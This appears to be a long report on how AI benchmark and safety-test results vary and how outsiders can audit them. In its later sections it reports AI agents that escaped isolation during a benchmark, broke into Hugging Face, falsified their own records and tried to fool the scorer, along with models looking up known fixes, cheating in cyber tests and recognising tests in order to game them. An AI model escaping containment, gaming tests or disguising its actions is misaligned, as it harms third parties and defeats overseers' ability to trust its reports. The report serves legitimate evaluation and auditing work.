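Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 11.7 points in the standard environment but only 7.7 in the strict one. About a third of the apparent benefit disappeared once the model could no longer easily look up the repairs. The benefit also differs between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained only 2.5 points between medium and extra-high effort in the standard environment.

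Extra attempts also raise scores. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* compares the company's coding agent with Claude Code on 100 tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both. Allowing three attempts per task instead of one added between six and nine percentage points. Without extended reasoning, Claude Code rose from 76 to 85 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 76 per cent chance of success on every task, three attempts would have given 1 − 0.24³, or 98.6 per cent. The gain was much smaller because the model tended to fail the same tasks each time.

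### The company and computers that run the model

Many cloud companies offer models that anyone can download, but some run them better than others. Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different companies. One model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80 per cent through the best company and under 40 per cent through the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

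Most of the problems Epoch describes have little to do with how well the model reasons. Some companies rejected requests because too many arrived at once, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, so part of the 40-point gap reflects the reliability of the service. Epoch normally removes such errors from the scores on its public benchmarking page.

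These faults were more common with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3. Outsiders are therefore most likely to get a misleadingly low score just after a release, when people are most interested in checking the developer's claims. Meta blamed cloud services for poor outside results on Llama 4. Epoch's measurements show that such faults can be large enough to matter, but not that they caused the poor Llama 4 results.

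The format in which a tester sends requests can also affect the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point gap on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most testing software supports.

Agent tasks also need a computer on which the model can run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes experiments in which scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by six points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to recalibrate each task's time, memory and processing power in version 4.0.

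Technical faults can also remove tasks from the test. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70 per cent. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 66.8 per cent (if it failed all 23 missing tasks) to 71.4 per cent (if it solved them all).

### Graders and faulty tasks

A grader that accepts only one form of an answer can mark correct answers wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark whose grader accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another example from the same research, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third-lowest among the models compared before the benchmark was revised and second afterward.

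Strict grading may be deliberate, though. In *Claude Fable 5*, a small personal test, the blogger 3h4x (2026) gave 30 prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked for answers with no explanation. The model passed 22 (73 per cent) under strict grading and 26 (87 per cent) when the blogger ignored any introductory sentence before the answer. Both scores are correct for what they measure, but the strict one measures whether the model follows instructions as well as whether it can do the task.

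The tasks themselves may be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken.

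Some of the tests required details missing from the task description, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. These faults push scores in opposite directions, so knowing how many tasks are broken is not enough to correct a score. The faults also limit what a high score can mean, because a model cannot reach one without passing some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if 30 per cent are broken, at least 10 per cent of all tasks must be both broken and passed.

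Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro and judged that it grades about a third of attempts wrongly. Datacurve published its audit alongside a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in finding faults.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only a few months earlier, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). For that earlier audit, OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of those, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of these faulty tasks could score at most 84 per cent. But Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 95 per cent for that Anthropic model, so it must have passed most of them, either because its own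 solutions happened to fit the tests or because it drew on the published ones. OpenAI had also warned that the benchmark's tasks and solutions had leaked into models' training data.

### Claude Fable 5: measuring the model or the product

Claude Fable 5 raised a further problem because some of its answers came from a different model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 as a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains how these safeguards worked. Separate programs called classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they chose to have refused prompts sent to Opus 4.8.

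Vals AI, a firm that tests models on professional and academic tasks, turned the fallback on because refusals were so common. Fable 5 then scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the second-highest result on Vals AI's list. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56 per cent and the model dropped to 94th place. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions, which Fable 5 had refused and Opus 4.8 had answered correctly. On the Vals Index, a combined score for economically useful tasks, the same change altered the score by only 0.2 points.

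Both GPQA scores are for a product that customers could use. A customer would get correct answers to about 93 per cent of the questions with the fallback on, and about 56 per cent without it. Neither score measures the accuracy of Fable 5 itself, because the model never received the flagged questions. Someone who wants to know how capable the model is, perhaps to judge what it could do if the safeguards failed, would need to test it without the classifiers. Outsiders could not run that test, and the result would apply to a system unavailable to the public.

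The evaluators handled this in different ways:

- Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the product with its fallback and counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. It reported a score of 64.9 on its combined index and disclosed that about 8 per cent of tasks had used the fallback.
- Vals AI also measured the product, but published scores both with the fallback and with refusals as failures.
- Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported results separately for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. It passed 22.8 per cent of these, against 23.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. With the tasks that Opus 4.8 had helped to complete included, the figures were 22.0 and 24.0 per cent.
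- Tessl, a software company, left out the 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and compared it with Opus 4.8 on the other 917. Fable 5 led by 92.9 to 92.0.
- ARC Prize did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

Leaving out the refused tasks comes closest to measuring the model, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the refused ones. For Fable 5.1, the next version, honest testers could publish three different scores from the same set of answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score was 22.9 per cent with their help and 10.7 per cent, or 28 solved tasks, if those 195 counted as failures. Counting only the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone, 28 successes would give a score of 42 per cent.

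Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so a tester who had saved only the final answers could not tell afterwards which of the two models had written each one.

The model's safeguards also changed while its name stayed the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on Mercor's software benchmark fell by about ten points to 54.8 per cent. Nearly all of the loss came from fault-diagnosis tasks, where the score fell from 69.7 to 50.3 per cent. Its score on a benchmark of professional office work barely changed, from 43.6 to 43.3 per cent. Someone who tried to reproduce the June coding score after the second release would have got a much lower result, even with the right model name,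 harness and settings.

Anthropic also recorded in its system card that it had changed the safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models, so that flagged requests now went to an Opus model. A reader comparing scores from different dates needs such a record to know which safeguards each test included.

### IQuest-Coder: an accurate report of a wrong score

On 1 January 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of a Beijing hedge fund, released the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1. The lab reported that the model, which has 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of much larger competitors.

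IQuestLab had used an outdated version of the SWE-bench test environment. Each SWE-bench task gives the model a copy of a software project from just before programmers fixed a bug. The outdated environment also contained the project's later history, so the model could look up the programmers' fix and copy it instead of working out a solution.

The model's solutions had passed the tests, so IQuestLab had accurately reported what its software measured. Anyone who repeated the run in the same environment would probably have got a similar score and concluded that the claim was sound. Outsiders found the fault by reading the model's step-by-step records, which IQuestLab had published. One commenter on Hacker News took that openness as a reason to assume an honest mistake, while another pointed out that the researchers could have caught it by looking at a single output.

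IQuestLab then reran the test in the corrected environment. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026) reports a new score of 76.2 per cent. The drop of 5.2 points corresponds to 26 of the 500 tasks, though some of it could be due to chance.

Cursor's experiments suggest that such access can distort scores much more. Cursor audited 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful solutions, mostly from the public web. In the strict environment, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, and Cursor calls the higher score "real in the narrow sense that the harness produced it". The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

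Removing the later history is not enough if the model can still search the web. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that deletes all history after the date of the original fault report and blocks network access.

### Sizes and disclosures

The sizes below come from particular models and benchmarks, and the effects cannot simply be added together.

| Source of variation | Measured size | What an outsider needs to reproduce the setting |
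|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | Up to 6 points on GPQA Diamond, not clearly distinguishable from chance | Full prompt, system message and sampling settings |
| Chance in agent tasks | 2 to 6 points between single runs | Number of runs and the score of each |
| Harness and tools | 0 to 15 points in most of the comparisons, 34 in an extreme case | Harness code or exact version, tools, and limits on steps and tokens |
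| Reasoning effort | 2.5 to 12 points | Effort level and token limit |
| Number of attempts | 6 to 9 points for three attempts instead of one | Attempts per task and the rule for combining them |
| Company serving the model | About 40 points for one newly released model | Company, date, interface, token limit and treatment of failed requests |
| Computing resources | 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Memory, processing power and time limit |
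| Grader | 13 points in one test of 30 prompts | Grading code, or the judge model and its instructions |
| Faulty tasks | At least 16% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% in SWE-bench Pro; net effect on scores unknown | Benchmark version, excluded tasks and result for each task |
| Refusals and fallback models | 0.2 to 38 points | Counting rule, fallback model, date, and which model answered each task |
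| Access to the answers | Less than 1 point to 21 points | Version of the test environment, network rules and step-by-step records |

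## Safety tests and red teaming repeated by outsiders

Outsiders can seldom repeat a safety test the way they can repeat a benchmark run, where the right harness, settings and grading rule should give a similar score. Red-teamers choose each attempt based on what the model has just done, so another team with the same instructions will make different attempts. Developers have good reason to keep successful attacks secret. They also often test a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and outsiders can get that version only from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings.

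It is easier to confirm that a safeguard failed than that it held. One break that others can reproduce proves that the safeguard can fail. If nobody breaks it, the result only gives a likely upper limit on how often attackers with the testers' skill and time would succeed.

### What an attack rate means

Suppose each attempt to break a safeguard has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. A developer that counts attempts will report that the safeguard held 99.5 per cent of the time. An outside team instead makes 200 attempts in a row and records whether any of them succeeded. The probability of at least one success is:

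*1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63*

The outside team would therefore break the safeguard in about 63 per cent of its series. Both reports are honest and describe the same safeguard, but one shows it almost never failing and the other shows it usually failing.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get help that a model's safeguards should prevent.) If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would get past the refusals would be 99.5 per cent for Sol and 59 per cent for Astra. With 50 attempts, the difference would almost disappear, with chances of nearly 100 per cent for Sol and 99 per cent for Astra.

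OpenAI's figure covers only the model's own refusals. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, may still stop a request that the model accepts, and an answer that isn't a refusal may be useless to an attacker. The figure also depends on which attacks are included in the test. OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing and uses automated attackers to look for new ones. An outside team using attacks unfamiliar to OpenAI could succeed more often without contradicting OpenAI's figure.

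In practice, attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 0.5 per cent could mean that each of 200 prompts works once in 200 tries, or that one prompt always works and the other 199 never do. A tester who tries each prompt once would expect one success in either case. But the safeguard is much weaker in the second case, because anyone who learns the successful prompt can use it every time. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to repeat each prompt and report the results for each one.

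A red team that finds nothing faces a similar problem. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 300 failed attempts therefore rule out only true rates above about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

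Even that limit can be too low. If ten people each try 30 variations on a single idea, the exercise may be closer to ten independent attempts than to 300, and ten failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. The limit also applies only to attackers like those in the test.

### A refusal rate that changed before release

SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. One of the tests consists of requests for help in evading the security screening of DNA orders, which the model should refuse:

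| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Separate screening programs off, early variant | 2.1% |
| Separate screening programs off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full safeguards, as in the public product | 100% |

SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found that the model refused almost no requests when the separate screening programs (classifiers) were off, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. SecureBio received an updated variant from OpenAI on 6 November.

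If OpenAI had reported only that the product refused every request, it would have been right, and an outsider with ordinary access would have confirmed the claim. But neither OpenAI nor the outsider would have noticed that one of the two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, was barely working. SecureBio considers these refusals important because the classifiers that form the other layer can fail, and because OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users.

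Nobody can now reproduce the 2.1 per cent figure by testing the public model. Such a test would give 100 per cent, which might wrongly suggest that SecureBio had made a mistake. A refusal rate also doesn't directly measure harm. When the early variant did not refuse, it sometimes replaced the hazardous material with something harmless before helping, although SecureBio warns that such help could still be useful for harmful purposes.

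### OpenAI's cyber rating and the Zero Energy test

OpenAI rates the risks of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

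GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports an outside test result. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested three models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

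GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

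These results are consistent with OpenAI's ratings for all three models, but they come from different tests than the ones behind those ratings. OpenAI's browser and operating-system findings relate mainly to the part of the definition about finding flaws in real software, while Zero Energy relates to the part about attacking a whole target from start to finish. If OpenAI had exaggerated what Astra did to the browser, the institute's test would not have revealed it. The browser's maker is better placed to check, since it can confirm whether the flaw exists and the exploit works.

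Zero Energy also falls short of the definition in some respects. Thesis9 points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error made the target easier than the institute intended, but it cannot explain why only the two Astra models succeeded if all three models had the same head start. The test also used only one network. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the success rate on that network above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but runs on one network, however many, provide much less information about others.

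In another outside test, the security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular and the institute agree that Astra is much more capable than Sol, but they differ on the size of the gap. On Zero Energy the success rate went from zero to 100 per cent, because a single hard target works like a threshold. Irregular's challenges vary in difficulty, so the same improvement raises the success rate more gradually.

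OpenAI's lower rating for Sol is harder to confirm than its Critical rating for Astra. A successful attack demonstrates a capability, but Sol may have failed either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not elicit it. A different harness or more computation could have changed the result.

### Three ways to count cheating

In its September launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards of the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

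The AI Security Institute had measured something similar in its own cyber tests, in which a model searches for a hidden piece of data within set limits. It counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules ban it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also tested Sol before release. According to the news site Forkast, METR defined cheating more narrowly, as exploiting bugs in the evaluation to get a better result.

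| Tester | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target on difficult or impossible tasks | 48% | GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| AI Security Institute | Banned or out-of-scope shortcuts in cyber tests | 12.6% | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% |
| METR | Exploiting bugs in the evaluation | Highest rate of any public model METR had evaluated | All lower |

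OpenAI's figure for Sol is almost four times the institute's. If the institute's runs were independent, its figure has a standard error of only about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI designed its test around situations in which a model has no permitted way to succeed, whereas a model in the institute's tests could often complete the task honestly. The higher figure is the worse one, so such gaps do not always favour the developer.

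The institute found a higher rate for GPT-5.4 than for Sol, which METR found to be the worst offender, but the difference is only 1.5 points and chance alone could easily produce it. The two organisations also counted different conduct, and METR may not have tested GPT-5.4 in the same way.

These outside figures concern earlier models, so they don't test OpenAI's most striking claim, the zero for Astra. The strength of that result depends on the number of cases. With 100 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and with 1,000 it could be 0.3 per cent. OpenAI also built the test after an incident in which its own models had behaved this way. If it trained Astra to avoid that behaviour in similar situations, the score may be a poor guide to how Astra behaves in unfamiliar ones. An outside team could check this by writing its own impossible tasks, which would test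 the claim better than rerunning OpenAI's.

The reported rate of cheating also depends on how testers detect it. When the AI Security Institute asked models afterwards whether they had broken any rules, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. A tester who relied on their answers would report a lower rate than one who read the records of what they did.

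### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's new test stems from an incident in July 2026, when the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

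OpenAI gave two accounts of why the agents carried out the attack. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test, but described these findings as preliminary. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions "a primary driver", but added that most agents already had the correct answers, and that many of these had continued the attack because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them.

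METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, told *Fortune* that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The agents then put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that they had solved the tasks properly.

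METR's conclusion contradicts OpenAI's July account but is close to its August one. The two August accounts may still differ because they describe different parts of the incident. OpenAI's timeline includes an agent searching for solutions on 9 July, two days before the main attack on Hugging Face. In both August accounts, the agents had misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found an answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

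#### How independent the investigation was

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They interviewed nine of its researchers and examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report.

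This was much more than an outsider could have learned from published material, but all the main records came from OpenAI. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, so METR could not use them to estimate how common the behaviour was among agents in general. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI shared 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board.

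METR then tested whether these records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. This is the same kind of check as tracing a platform's removals to its statements of reasons.

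The agents had also tried to falsify their own records, a problem that platform audits don't have. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had deliberately disguised. All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more successful ones. It also could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages, because they had gained control of the message storage system before OpenAI made the copy that METR used.

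The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious. METR checked samples of the work by hand but acknowledged that it might have missed errors or deliberate deception. Using an unrelated model for part of the analysis would have reduced this risk.

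#### What the two reports can confirm

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Those 700 are more than half of the agents on the board but a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Either share could be a fair summary, the first of how agents behaved once they could communicate and the second of how often a test run ended in an attack.

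METR attributed about 95 per cent of the agents to an internal research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. This agrees with OpenAI's incident report, which identifies the internal model as the main cause. However, the two reports are not separate measurements, because both draw on OpenAI's records and METR's work informed OpenAI's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

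METR also did not examine OpenAI's response, where the company had most reason to protect its reputation. In its own report, OpenAI criticizes that response and discloses that a monitoring tool had flagged earlier activity by ExploitGym agents on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

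Hugging Face's records provide a more independent check, because Hugging Face had investigated the break-in before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI found stolen logins among its agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. The evidence linking the agents to the break-in therefore does not depend on OpenAI's word.

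Comparing the reports also suggests that a high score on ExploitGym could overstate how many of the benchmark's intended flaws a model can exploit, even if OpenAI reported the score correctly. OpenAI found that, before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. That leaves 700 tasks, or 78 per cent, with at least one correct answer. But METR reports that the benchmark's creators consider 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. If they are right, the models had found answers to at least 8 to 18 per cent of the tasks by some other route. That is plausible, since OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer.

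### When a model recognises the test

The ExploitGym agents identified their task as a test and planned around the scorer. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its training or evaluation works to get a better result. When a model does this, an outsider who repeats the developer's test can get the same wrong result, as can happen with a faulty answer key.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10 per cent of real tasks but in only 1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate will be:

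*(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.9%*

If a developer and an outsider each run 1,000 such tests, both will probably report around 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Their results agree, but both are about a fifth of the true rate. More runs would reduce the standard error without bringing the figure closer to the true rate. If the outsider wrote more realistic tests and the model recognised only half of them, the measured rate would rise to 5.5 per cent. The outsider might then seem to have caught the developer understating the problem, although both had reported honestly.

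Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. The ExploitGym agents did, because their attack was meant to satisfy a scorer that would not exist in ordinary work. A test like this might overstate how often the same model would break into other companies' systems for a customer. So testers who know that a model recognised a test cannot assume that its real behaviour is worse than the result suggests.

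A model can also be wrong about what a test is for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. Forkast reports that in about 70 per cent of the cases where the model tried to game one of these tests, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. A strategy based on a wrong guess might leave the score unchanged or push it in either direction, so its effect is hard to correct for.

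Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how OpenAI's staff use its coding tool, Codex. Outside testers who lack records of such use have to invent realistic tasks, and if they take their ideas from the same published tests as the developer, the model may recognise both sets of tasks as tests.

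Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. METR and OpenAI could both identify the agents' motives in July largely because the agents had written them down. This method may be less reliable with newer models. InfoQ reports that the system card for GPT-6 Astra records a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. A new model that mentions tests less often in its reasoning may be recognising fewer of them, or it may just be writing less about them.

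## The records and access that a check of AI results needs

Some disputes over AI results remain unsettled because only the developer holds the test records. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reran the hallucination test whose score changed twice within about a day, or which version of Llama 4 produced each of Meta's scores. A researcher who doubts a platform's total can at least count the statements of reasons it files, but AI developers file nothing comparable.

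### One record for each attempt

For AI results, the equivalent of a statement of reasons would be a record of one attempt at one task, which the harness could save automatically. The table shows an example for the invented Model A, which solved 360 of 500 programming tasks for a score of 72 per cent.

| Field | Example entry | What a checker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and attempt | Run 14, attempt 1 of 1 | Whether the model had extra tries |
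| Checkpoint | Fingerprint of the model file | Whether the developer released the version it tested |
| Model that answered | Model A, no fallback | Whether another model took over |
| Date | 3 September 2026 | Which safeguards were active |
| Task | Benchmark version 2, task 217 | Whether the task has known faults |
| Prompt | Full text, with standing instructions | Whether the wording helped the model |
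| Harness | Version 5.1, with all settings | Whether rival models ran under the same conditions |
| Tools | Command line, no internet | Whether the model could look up the answer |
| Limits | High effort, 100,000 tokens, 30 minutes | Whether customers can buy the same performance |
| Output | Every step and the final answer | How the model reached its answer |
| Grader | Automatic tests, version 3 | Whether the score follows from the output |
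| Score | Pass | What to add up |
| Exclusion | None | Which tasks the developer dropped, and why |

A checker needs to know a harness's settings as well as its version number, because testers can change the settings. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by turning on two harness settings.

A model's name isn't enough either, since Claude Fable 5 kept its name when its safeguards changed. The fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a different string. A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model, and an auditor who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one.

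Customers never receive the file, so they can't make that comparison. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to help confirm that the product on sale contains the model they examined.

Developers could not publish every field, because readers could use the full record of a successful attack on a model's biological safeguards to repeat it. The DSA addresses a similar problem by requiring platforms to remove personal data before they file a statement. An AI developer could publish the fields needed for counting and give only auditors the prompt and output. It could also publish a hash of the withheld text so that nobody could alter the text unnoticed. Outsiders could then recount the successes but not check whether each attack had succeeded, just as they can count the removal of the Portuguese comment but cannot read it.

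### Recomputing the score and rerunning a sample

Anyone can recompute a published score if there is one record per attempt. For Model A, a checker counts the passes, divides by the number of tasks and gets 72 per cent. If the developer had reported 75 per cent by dropping 20 tasks, the checker would see this in the exclusion field. The checker could use the same count to detect a score that combined several checkpoints or allowed three attempts per task.

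This is a consistency check, since the developer wrote both the records and the summary. To find out whether the records are right, an auditor needs to draw a random sample, mark each saved output again, and rerun each task on the same checkpoint under the recorded settings. The developer has to hand over all the records, or at least their hashes, before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise it could correct only the records it knew the auditor would examine.

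#### How many records to draw

If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong record is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 5 per cent of records are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong record (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951). If 1 per cent are wrong, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.950). The formula assumes a large set of records. In a set of 500 with five wrong, a sample of 225 is enough.

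A sample of 59 attempts is often enough to check a benchmark score. If the developer wrongly marked 5 per cent of all attempts as passes, the score would be five points too high. An error rate of 1 per cent would add only one point, less than the two-point standard error of Model A's score.

Safety results need more care because one wrong record can change the conclusion. If only one of 1,000 attacks succeeded and the developer recorded it as a failure, a random sample of 299 outputs would miss that error 70 per cent of the time. Re-marking all 1,000 outputs would be safer.

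One error in a sample of 59 records is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to 9 per cent, so the auditor would have to draw a larger sample to estimate the rate.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises a wrong record on seeing it. Marking the final answers again would not have exposed the fault in IQuest-Coder's test, because the copied solutions did pass, so someone had to read the steps that led to them. If the problem is common, reading a few records can be enough. In Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from looking up the known fix, so three successes picked at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these.

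#### Comparing the rerun with the original

A model's answers vary between runs, so one task that passed originally and fails in the rerun proves nothing. The auditor has to look at the changes in both directions. If the original run was honest and the conditions are the same, tasks should switch from pass to fail about as often as from fail to pass. With *a* switches from pass to fail and *b* from fail to pass, an approximate test is:

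*z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)*

Suppose the auditor reruns 100 tasks and 15 results change, 11 from pass to fail and four from fail to pass. Then z is 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If 13 of the 15 changes were in the same direction, z would be 2.8, which chance would rarely produce.

The sample of tasks to rerun must include failures as well as successes. If a model solves certain tasks only half of the time, it will fail about half of the ones it originally passed when an auditor reruns them. An auditor who reran only the successes would therefore see an apparent decline even if the developer had reported the original score honestly.

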